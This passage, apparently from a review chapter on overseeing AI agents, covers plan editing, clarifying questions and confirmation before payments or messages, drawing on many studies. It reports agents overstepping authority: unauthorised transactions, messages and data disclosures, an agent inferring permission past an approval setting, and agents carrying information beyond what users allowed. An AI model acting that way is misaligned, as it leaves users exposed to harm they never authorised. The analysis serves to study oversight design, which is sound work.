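The changes users make depend on whether the task has a right answer. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. The participants ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Seven edited plans beforehand, usually to add their own preferences. Ten changed something while the agent was working, with mixed success, and three complained that the system had not incorporated their changes. One participant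 said she was "generally quite lenient on the plans" because she did not know exactly how the system worked.

When a task has a right answer, edits are mostly repairs. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gave eight technically experienced people half an hour to fix a failed run by a team of agents. The participants could change any message that one agent had sent to another, including the plan, and restart the work from that point. They made 24 edits:

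- Fourteen made an instruction more specific. One participant replaced a request to find the baseball player with the most walks by an instruction to sort the table by walks and read the first row.
- Five made an instruction simpler, for example by cutting the second half of a two-part request.
- Five changed the approach, for example by suggesting that the agents use code instead of searching the web.

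Only two of the eight reached the right answer, both by editing a message near the beginning. This is some support for correcting a plan before the work starts. But unlike a user reviewing a new plan, these people knew that the run had failed and had a list of its errors.

Several edits failed because participants didn't know how the agents processed instructions. Some told the web-browsing agent to visit three sites and gather information from each, but it could do only one thing per instruction. The currency plan failed for much the same reason. A plan that makes sense to a person can still fail if the software interprets it differently.

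Users also have to choose between changing a plan by hand and asking the model to change it, and neither is entirely safe. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this choice with 13 people from an industrial research laboratory. The prototype, AMBIPOM, shows a plan as a diagram of linked boxes, each assigned to a specialised agent. The participants answered eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born, starting from plans that could contain errors. For half of the questions they used a basic version, in which they could comment on the whole plan or change boxes by hand. For the other half they could also comment on a selected part and have the model merge or split boxes.

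The extra tools did not improve the answers. Participants got 37 of 52 right with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the richer one, a gap that could easily be chance with so few people. However, they found changing boxes less tiring with the extra tools. Typing a comment took less mental effort than changing the boxes by hand, but participants felt the result matched their intention less well. One compared asking for a new version of the whole plan to "rolling a dice", because the model might spoil parts that were already right.

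He, Kim and colleagues also measured that risk, using 1,150 plans they had deliberately damaged. When the model rewrote a whole plan to make one correction, it left at least 97 percent of the other steps unchanged on average. When it saw only the part that needed fixing, the rest stayed the same by design, but the repaired part often no longer fitted with it. On arithmetic problems, these partial repairs led to the right answer 55 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for full rewrites. So it is usually better for the model to revise the whole plan and for the user to recheck the steps they had already accepted. One participant asked for a display of what had changed, which would make rechecking much quicker.

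Users may check an agent's work less carefully as a session goes on. The AMBIPOM participants used language models daily and said they usually verify the output, and ten of the 13 reviewed the plan carefully before running anything. But the researchers saw them check intermediate results early in the session and accept plausible ones later, as they tired and hurried to finish. Participants worked through eight questions in sessions lasting from 70 minutes to nearly three hours, so the study may overstate how fast attention fades in ordinary use. Magentic-UI's users sometimes accepted questionable steps within a single hour. One noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it".

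### How much a good correction can achieve

These studies measure two things at once, whether corrections work and whether users can find the right ones. Two tests come close to isolating the first by replacing the user with a very capable reviewer.

Mozannar and colleagues replaced the user with a language model and ran Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and calculation. The simulated user commented on the plan and helped when the agent got stuck.

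| Who helped the agent | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% |
| A stronger model | 42.6% |
| An equally strong model with a human-written solution plan | 51.9% |

Even in the last condition, the agent asked for help in only 10 percent of the questions, so the gain seems to require little effort from the user. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18 percent of questions where the agent had none, and the researchers did not report how much of the gain came from the plan comments alone. They call the results a lower bound because a real person can step in at any time. That seems optimistic, since a real person seldom has a worked solution at hand and might not need the agent if she did.

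Venkatesan and colleagues tested their agent, Plover, on 38 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier tests by others. Plover finished 12 without help. The lead author, serving as the human expert, then supervised new attempts at the other 26 and could edit the remaining steps of the plan, type a short hint such as which of two menus to use, or mark a spot on the screen. Seventeen of the 26 tasks succeeded completely and six partly, with about two interventions per task. No intervention took longer than half a minute.

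The researchers present this as an upper limit because the person making the corrections had designed the system. They also did not rerun the 26 tasks without help, and agents sometimes succeed on a second try, so some of the improvement may not be due to the corrections. In two of the three tasks that still failed, the plan was wrong from the start and errors had piled up, so fixing one step at a time could not bring the work back on course. Plover never rewrites steps it has already carried out, which protects finished work but also leaves early mistakes in place. For tasks like these, users need to correct the plan before the agent starts.

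### Memory and the feeling that the result is one's own

The experiments on plan review measured trust, effort, satisfaction and success, but not whether people could say afterwards what they had agreed to. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who used AI to produce something. It concerns both memory and psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) uses to mean the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), which concerns preparing for a negotiation, asks people to rate three statements about this feeling: the preparation felt like my own work, I feel responsible for its content, and it reflects my own reasoning. People may agree with some of these statements and not others. For example, the manager who accepts the Lisbon itinerary may feel responsible for the booking even though none of the reasoning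 behind it was hers.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who wrote code with ChatGPT finished sooner and did better on the task than those who worked alone, but they remembered less of the material, both immediately and at a later test. On average, they said 45 percent of the submitted code was their own, compared with 81 percent in the group without AI. Seven percent called themselves the full primary author, and 38 percent gave that role to ChatGPT. The study's explanation is that people find it hard to feel ownership of something they took little part in making. If that is right, it should also apply to a plan that someone accepts after a glance, though approving a plan and then using the result differs from submitting code for a test.

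Before agents were common, research on AI-written text had described an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people did not feel that they owned the text but still presented themselves as its authors.

People's own accounts suggest what might strengthen the feeling of ownership. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents compared a task that felt like theirs with one that didn't. A technology executive felt little ownership of an Amazon refund that an AI agent had negotiated for him, but much more of graphic novels that AI had helped him adapt from his own books. An engineer put the difference down to how strong his initial vision was and how much work he had already done. A lawyer said, "I rewrite all communication generated by AI so I own it". A software tester felt no difference between his two examples. These are untested individual recollections, but most of them point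 to what the person contributed rather than whether they gave permission.

The one direct comparison of working with and without a plan is consistent with this. When Kumar and colleagues asked who was creatively responsible for the spreadsheet, 16 of the 24 participants named themselves after using plan mode, and 14 did after using the agent that started at once. That difference is too small to be evidence that seeing and accepting a plan makes the result feel more like one's own. Rewriting the plan might do more, as it does for the lawyer, but only two participants edited the list, too few to show such an effect.

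## Asking clarifying questions

A plan shows the user choices that the agent has already made, and she has to spot the ones she would have made differently. With a clarifying question, the agent asks her about one gap before filling it. Answering usually takes less effort than checking a plan, but each question interrupts her. The Lisbon trip alone had six gaps, so the agent has to decide which ones to ask about.

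### Weighing a question against a guess

The standard rule is that an agent should ask when it expects guessing to do more harm than asking. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out an early version in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for the email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her whether she did, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. An unwanted question usually annoys her less than an unwanted appointment, but if she does want the appointment, the question only slows her down. Choosing the option with the highest expected value produces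 two probability thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Users could set the thresholds.

An agent that has to book a trip already knows that the user wants a hotel, so only the threshold between asking and acting matters. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a question. The agent should ask if

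(1 − p) × L > c

We can apply the rule to the Lisbon hotel with invented numbers. The agent is 70 percent confident that the user would choose the hotel beside the venue. A wrong guess would be as bad for her as losing 40 euros, counting both money and annoyance. Guessing therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12 euros. If answering a question takes time and attention worth 5 euros to her, the agent should ask.

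Now suppose the agent sees from her past bookings that she always stays beside the venue, which raises its confidence to 95 percent. The expected loss from guessing falls to 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the agent should assume she wants the hotel beside the venue and report that assumption. With these numbers, guessing is better than asking whenever the agent's confidence is above 87.5 percent. Reporting the assumption also reduces the loss from a wrong guess, because she can cancel the room if she learns of the mistake in time.

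The loss is harder to estimate than it seems here, because her budget can't cover both the hotel beside the venue and the refundable fare. An agent that estimates the loss for each gap separately would miss this.

### Putting the rule into an agent

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a version of the rule for language models, called REVOIR. Before each reply, it goes through three steps:

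1. A model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each candidate question, the system simulates the answers the user might give and estimates how much better its next action would suit her if it had them.
3. It subtracts the cost to her of reading and answering the question. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once.

The question that would most reduce the agent's uncertainty may not be worth asking. The agent may have no idea which of the Lisbon user's two cards she prefers, but the answer doesn't matter because both draw on the same account.

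In a test on household tasks where simulated users had unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a case where the user could easily correct a wrong answer. REVOIR often skipped the question in this case because a first attempt followed by a correction gave it the same information. Skipping the question works for a draft budget but not for a message that colleagues have already read.

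The method depends on the list the model makes in the first step. If no item on it includes a sick parent, a question about refunds will seem worthless, so an overconfident agent can apply the rule correctly and still fail to ask. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the agent must look or ask however small the chance that its action conflicts with something. This protects the user from bad estimates but leads to more questions.

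### When the user wants to choose

The rule counts only the outcome. If the agent were certain which hotel the user would pick, it would never ask, even if she enjoys picking hotels or thinks the choice should be hers. To include this, add a term v for what making the choice is worth to her, so that the agent asks if

(1 − p) × L + v > c

At 95 percent confidence, the expected loss from guessing is 2. If choosing is worth 4 to her, the left side is 6 and the agent should ask after all. But v can also be negative. It might be −8 for someone who handed over the trip to avoid thinking about hotels. Then, even at 70 percent confidence, the left side would be only 4, too low to justify asking.

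The agent also has to estimate v. Her past bookings are little help because they show which hotels she chose but not whether she liked making the choice. The agent could ask her once which kinds of choices she wants to make herself and apply the answer to later trips.

A user may also want the agent to ask for her permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes "Which of the two files do you mean?", which asks for a fact, from "May I permanently delete this file?", which asks for permission. An agent can need permission even when it has every fact, and confirmations before payments and messages exist to get that permission.

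### Asking too little and too much

Researchers can measure how well models choose their questions by removing information from a task and giving the agent a simulated user to ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *LHAW* with 285 variants of long tasks in office work, coding and online tool use. They deleted one or two pieces of information, such as a threshold or a file's location, and ran agents on each variant to see whether the loss mattered. In some variants every run failed, and in others the agent could work out the missing piece.

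The table shows results for four of the five models on 100 variants of tool-use tasks. A model counted as successful if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full instructions | Information missing, no questions | Information missing, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
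| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered much of the loss, but none of the four models returned to its original score. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt and gained less than half as much per question as Sonnet 4.5. A model judge found needless questions in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions. But on the coding tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69 to 91 percent, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of attempts and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

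Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. When told the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When told the user was a "very busy" executive, it asked 124 and kept about two thirds of the improvement from the 266 questions. So a sentence in the instructions can change how much a model asks, and the first questions it drops are mostly the less useful ones.

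These models are about a year old, but newer ones still choose their questions badly. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds put each task in their own words, often leaving out requirements. The agents met 69 percent of the requirements with the original wording but only 44 percent with the users' wording. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24 percent of those questions were about something the user had omitted.

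The researchers then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the users' own wording did not improve, going from 43 to 42 percent. On the original, complete instructions for tasks such as sending an email, its score fell from 58 to 47 percent because the simulated user replied with new constraints that the scoring did not recognise. Real users may well mean the constraints they add when asked, so the drop is partly due to the scoring.

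Better questions would also recover only some of the lost points. Among the runs that scored lower than with the original wording, 17 percent lost points only on things the user had never mentioned. In 60 percent, the agent acted on what the user said and still got it wrong.

Success rates can also hide missing questions, because an agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that asks. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that choose items on websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. The researchers reviewed 78 successful runs on ambiguous requests. The agent picked the item while the request could still mean something else in 69 of them, and it had received a clarifying answer before picking in only three.

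Models may fail to ask partly because they do not notice the gaps, but Pochampally's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. He gave ten models the same scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action and could choose to check with the user, and in the other it had to do the task itself with tools. All ten checked less often when doing the task, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. More thinking may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

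Agents that ask more freely can also ask needless questions. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tests agents that turn an engineer's written brief into a computed design for a part. Allowing questions corrected all six remaining misreadings, but it also led to 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. When the researchers let the agent ask only about items it had marked as assumptions, the needless questions disappeared. However, three correct results were also lost because the agent failed to ask about some of those assumptions.

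### Stating an assumption

An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the user what it assumed. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models handle 86 everyday tasks. GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models more often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. The paper gives the example of a traveller who relies on public transport, books accommodation from the agent's plan, and only then finds out that the plan assumes a car.

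An agent can sometimes avoid both asking and assuming by covering several possibilities. When asked how to limit a child's time on a tablet, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several. Covering several possibilities works for advice, where extra text is harmless, but a booking agent can't cover both Lisbon hotels without paying for two rooms, unless one can be cancelled.

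### Which questions are worth asking

Some missing information matters much more than the rest, and users can supply only some of what is missing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both problems using real bug reports from software projects. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports without certain kinds of information, then gave 700 of these versions to a coding agent that could not ask questions. The agent fixed 23.7 percent of the bugs, compared with 43.8 percent when it had the full reports.

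They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure contributed most (0.18 on their scale), followed by details about how to build the fix (0.10) and the behaviour the user expected (0.06). The margins of error overlap, so this order is only a rough guide, but it suggests that asking what went wrong is often more useful than asking what the user wants, at least for bugs.

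For a question to be useful, the user also has to be able to answer it. Most people can report which version of Python they use or paste an error message, but few can describe the order in which a program's internal components run. As models asked more questions, the share the user could answer fell and success levelled off.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for the coding agent. They first showed it 3,000 examples, and then rewarded it for questions with four properties:

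- The report does not already answer them.
- They are specific to the report, and not stock questions that would fit any bug.
- The user could answer them.
- They ask for the kinds of information that had mattered most in the earlier analysis.

| Who asked the questions | Questions per task | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

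CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41 percent fewer questions. For one report about stray spaces in a PDF, it first asked for a screenshot, while GPT-5 asked the user to examine the typesetting code. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent, hardly better than not asking. Most of the finished model's questions still could not be answered from the full report. The simulated user took its answers from that report, and a real user might know more or less.

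*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a further risk of training on a simulated user. If the simulated user reveals the whole goal in reply to any question, the model learns to ask vague questions. Deng, Li and colleagues therefore used a strict simulator that answered only specific and relevant questions. Their method raised success in customer-service tasks by 3.7 percent and added an average of 0.3 steps per task.

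A model that is prompted but not trained to ask for clarification may do worse than chance at telling clear requests from ambiguous ones. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a small model questions about financial tables and let it decide whether to ask for clarification. It asked on 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones. After training with a penalty for each kind of mistake, it asked on 87 percent of the ambiguous questions, but still on 26 percent of the clear ones.

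### Testing whether the answer would change the program

For code, an agent can check whether a question matters by trying out the answers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConTra*, built a filter that works as follows:

1. The model writes a large set of possible questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It drops questions that have nothing to do with what the program should do, and questions that the instruction already answers.
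3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other, and runs all six on the same inputs.
4. It keeps the question only if the two groups give different results on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in a group have to agree, so that a single faulty program does not decide the matter.
5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, and drops any that the user's earlier answers have settled.

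Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 incomplete programming tasks, each with a list of key questions, and 80 complete ones. The agent could ask up to five questions.

| Model | Key questions it asked, alone | With the filter | Share of its questions that were key, alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 37% | 59% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16% | 37% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 44% | 45% | 59% |

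On their own, all three models missed most of the key questions, and many of the questions they asked were unnecessary. With the filter, they found more of the key questions, but still fewer than half.

On the climbing gym's website, the filter would probably keep a question about session length, because a program with a thirty-minute session and one with a thirty-day session behave differently when a customer comes back after two hours. It would probably drop the question of whether to write the password code or use a library, since both programs would log customers in the same way. The filter finds only questions whose answers change how the program behaves, so it can miss choices that matter for other reasons. Here, the developer would still care about the library because of the security updates.

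### Questions during the work

Many questions come up only after the agent has started. The agent can then stop and ask, look for the answer itself, or carry on with the parts that don't depend on it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse this choice mathematically. Suppose that the missing fact is somewhere in the user's records with probability p, and that a single search finds it with probability a if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

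p × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k)

Suppose the Lisbon agent is searching her email for a reason she might have to cancel. With invented values of 0.6 for p and 0.5 for a, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 percent chance. At some point, asking her is a better choice than searching again. If nobody has written anything about the surgery, all the searches will fail, and only she can tell the agent.

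Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early, because the user can answer while it works. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. For example, an agent that asked the user what day she has to be home could withdraw the question if it found the birthday party in her calendar.

The problem gets harder when one person supervises several agents. In an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one agent asks which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, while another asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both wait for the same person. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each task separately is always best, because answering one question delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each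 other. Its costs were on average within 0.07 percent of the optimum in 864 simulated cases, and 18 to 31 percent below those of three common rules. They assume that the agents know the probabilities and that the user always answers correctly, so these figures are optimistic for real work.

According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks the user when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask while continuing work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it proceeds on "sensible assumptions where appropriate" and waits only for consequential decisions.

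Asking during the work is safe only if the agent asks before taking the step the question concerns. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should have stopped or asked. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of the pairs. Some agents noticed the problem only after causing harm. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and reported that the rebooking had failed.

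### The agent writes the options

Coding agents often show a question as a card with a few ready-made answers and a box for typing another. Clicking is quicker than writing, and users can learn from the options about a choice they have never considered, such as session length. But the agent decides which missing details to ask about and which answers to offer.

For the Lisbon hotel, the card might offer "beside the venue, 570 euros" and "across town, 450 euros". The user might well click the first, because it is more convenient and within her limit. The card leaves out that the first option rules out a refundable flight. If the options were "beside the venue, with a ticket you can't refund" and "across town, with a refundable ticket", she would almost certainly click the second. Both cards are accurate, and the agent's choice between them largely settles which hotel she gets. The box for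 another answer doesn't help, because she has no reason to use it.

The user also can't answer questions the agent doesn't ask. In the spreadsheet study, people stated many requirements only in reply to the agent's questions, so its choice of topics probably influenced what they asked for. A user can push back by asking which assumptions the agent made without consulting her. That gives her a list to check, but the agent also writes that list, and the engineering agents failed to ask about things they had marked as assumptions.

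### When the user does not answer

Some designs let the user skip a question, and the agent then writes its own answer into the plan, for example "Hotel: beside the venue (assumed)". The user can still object if they read that line. When GPT-6 Astra continues after an unanswered question, the user may not be able to object until the work is done.

In both cases the agent treats silence as consent. LookOut instead waited for a while if the user ignored its question, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without scheduling anything. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy to reply. This suited LookOut because it offered help that nobody had requested. But a user who has asked for a trip to Lisbon wants one, and an agent that gave up whenever she was in a meeting would leave her without a flight.

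The agent still can't infer much from her silence. She may have read the question and been happy with either answer, or she may be on a plane. The chance that she won't answer also weakens the case for asking. At 70 percent confidence, guessing about the hotel costs 12 on average. If she answers only one question in three, asking saves her 4 on average, which may not be enough to justify the interruption. Afterwards, a question with no objection can look like agreement, even if she never saw the question.

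So it matters a lot which decisions count as consequential, because the agent waits for a reply only on those. Usually the model classifies them. A coding agent could easily treat the gym's session length as routine, ask about it, get no reply and set it to thirty days.

Horvitz suggests limiting the damage by doing less when unsure. When LookOut could not tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week in the calendar and let the user pick. Likewise, if the user hasn't answered its question about the hotel, an agent could reserve a room that she can cancel for free and keep the question open until the cancellation deadline.

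## Requiring confirmation before consequential steps

An agent that gets no answer to a question can often proceed on an assumption. It shouldn't do that with a payment, because the money will be gone by the time the user objects. Payments and other consequential steps therefore need confirmation. Somebody has to decide beforehand which steps are consequential, and the agent has to recognise those steps when it reaches them.

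### Which steps count

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, could order groceries or write emails through a web browser. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the agent's safety tests, the company sorted Operator's actions by how much harm they could do to the user or others and how easy they were to reverse. When buying shoes, Operator could search the shop and go to the checkout by itself, but it was supposed to ask before completing the purchase. OpenAI considered some tasks, such as buying or selling shares, too risky even with a confirmation, and did not let Operator do them.

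OpenAI also had Operator attempt 100 everyday tasks without its safeguards. Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and the user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, a food order with the wrong item, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two cases in which Operator wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk. A rule requiring confirmation only for payments would have missed all of these except the food order.

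OpenAI's current guidance for developers of computer-use agents is more detailed. It sorts steps by how much say the user needs:

| The user's part | OpenAI's examples | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| She takes over and does the step herself | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning | The hotel's website triggers a security warning |
| The agent always asks just before the step | Payments, deletions, messages to other people, new software | Paying for the flight; telling her team that she will be away |
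| Her original instruction is enough, if it clearly allows the step | Logging in, uploading or moving files, passing on private data for a purpose she named | Logging in to her airline account |

The levels depend largely on how much harm an action could do and whether it can be undone. Deleting a file always needs a confirmation, but moving one doesn't if the instruction allowed it, since the user can move it back. Typing private data such as a passport number into a form counts as sending it, and so does opening a web address that contains it. A website can read a field before anyone presses "submit", so asking for confirmation at that point would be too late.

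Permission also has to come from the user's own words. Text on a web page, in an email or in a document she uploaded doesn't count, however official it looks. If the hotel's page states that guests have already agreed to a deposit, the agent still has to ask her.

A user can allow an agent in advance to accept a website's own "are you sure?" warnings. Those warnings are also confirmations, designed for a person to answer. When the agent accepts them itself, its own stops to ask the user become more important.

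### A rule for the model or a stop in the software

A confirmation policy is a set of written instructions. The model has to notice that a step falls under the policy, and if it doesn't, the policy has no effect. Software can instead check each action before carrying it out. OpenAI wants developers to do both, because instructions "complement these controls but do not replace them". Its guidance and sample code describe a software stop that works roughly like this:

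1. The model proposes an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen.
2. The developer's program decides whether to carry it out, ask the user or hand control to her.
3. Just before an approved click, the program checks that it still lands on the right button, because the page may have changed since the approval.
4. If the user refuses, the program does not carry out the action, and it tells the model what has and hasn't happened.

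Step 2 is easy when the developer knows the page. In one of OpenAI's samples, the agent fills in a form for a visitor's badge, and the program lets it type only the name Mira and click only the button that creates the badge. On an unfamiliar website, the program may receive only the coordinates of a click, such as 405 pixels from the left and 157 from the top, and it's hard to determine from these whether the button there is labeled "search" or "pay now". Agents can also write short scripts that perform many actions at once, so OpenAI advises developers to put the checks inside the functions that the scripts use.

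General-purpose agents therefore depend heavily on the model's judgement, and users can't always tell how heavily. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked before every action that needed a permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a browser on a remote computer, they could not set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail freely. The model may still ask before it sends an email, because OpenAI trains its agents to do so, but users have no setting that guarantees it.

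A confirmation setting can also be less reliable than its label suggests. When Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for an email tool in the Claude chatbot, Claude created a draft without asking. It explained that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, and OpenAI's rules would not require a stop there either. But a user who chose that setting would expect the software to stop every time, and here a model was deciding whether to stop.

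### Watch mode

Watch mode requires the user to be present while the agent works, instead of asking a question. On sites where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as an email service, Operator paused as soon as the user became inactive or left the page. A message then let the user keep the task paused or resume monitoring it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar design for ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 release that combined Operator with a research tool. Once that agent used its visual browser in a sensitive place, such as a bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task.

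The site triggers the pause, so the model doesn't have to detect that it is about to do something risky. Software can recognise a site much more easily than the meaning of a click. But the user saves almost no time. If the Lisbon agent opened her email to look up the conference dates, she would have to stay with it until it had finished booking.

Watch mode also detects only whether the user is present, not whether she is paying attention. It pauses when she switches to another page, but she can keep the page open, move the mouse now and then, and think about something else. OpenAI described the feature as a launch arrangement that it might revisit.

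### How often agents ask

OpenAI tested whether these agents stopped where they should. The measure, confirmation recall, is the share of steps needing a confirmation at which the agent asked for one. Operator reached 92 percent on 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action. ChatGPT agent reached 91.0 percent, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were faults of the test. On three critical kinds of step it did better:

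| Step | Asked first |
|---|---|
| Changing who has access to something, such as a shared document | 100.0% |
| Sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% |
| Completing a financial transaction | 100.0% |

Recall leaves out needless stops. An agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent, and nobody would use it.

It also leaves out the user's answer. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent. Operator asked for confirmation at nearly the same rate, so the estimate probably treats every mistake as prevented once the user had a chance to see it. People do not catch mistakes that reliably. In the experiment on approval screens described below, they approved between a quarter and a half of the steps they should have refused.

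### What a written policy changes

Later tests measured outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that came out in September 2026, two months before its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI placed several models in simulated workplace programs for email, messaging, web browsing and sales. The tasks were deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous instructions and things that were easy to mix up, but each had a safe way to finish. Every model did them with and without a confirmation policy, which told it when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The table shows how often the models caused harm that the user had not authorised:

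| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data disclosed | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

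The rate for transactions can be higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated it only from tasks in which the agent could spend money.

The policy prevented more than half of the older model's misaligned outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's, probably mainly because Astra had already learned most of the behaviour the policy requires. OpenAI trained it to be careful with consequential actions, and without any policy it made fewer unauthorised transactions than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. Astra's overall gain is also small enough that it could be due to chance, and OpenAI gives no margins of error.

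The test compared agents with and without written instructions, and agents without them could still stop and ask, as Astra may have done often. The results therefore don't show that confirmations matter less for better models. OpenAI does not report how many times the models asked in either condition, so the test can't show how much the stops contributed or how many were needless.

A written policy may not be able to prevent the outcomes that remain. An agent that wrongly believes the user has approved a purchase will read a rule about approvals and conclude that it has complied. Only a stop outside the model would catch this. The policy still helped Astra most in tests involving money, but even with it, about one in 23 of these tests ended in an unauthorised transaction. This is consistent with ChatGPT agent's perfect score a year earlier, because the older test counted whether the agent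 asked before a payment, while the newer one was designed to mislead the agent about what the user had allowed.

### Agents that keep working

A confirmation usually covers one step in one task. Keeping track of what it covers is harder with "dots", the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in late September 2026. Dots run on Astra, follow up on recurring work by email and text message, and have their own confirmation policy. In early tests, OpenAI found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. Rewriting the policy fixed these weaknesses in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

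Dots adapted in all 17 test cases where the user's permission explicitly changed while it was working. It did worse when it had to infer the limits of its permission over a series of tasks. OpenAI gave it an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and often changed what it was allowed to do without announcing it. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7 percent of runs with ten. None led to a severe breach.

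If the Lisbon user lets an agent share her travel dates with the conference organisers, for example, it may later give them to a hotel chain without asking her, because she already approved something similar.

### The Lisbon booking at the checkout

Suppose that the agent follows rules like OpenAI's and that the user has told it only to book the trip for under 900 euros. It might proceed like this:

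1. It searches for flights out on Tuesday and back on Friday, sorted by price.
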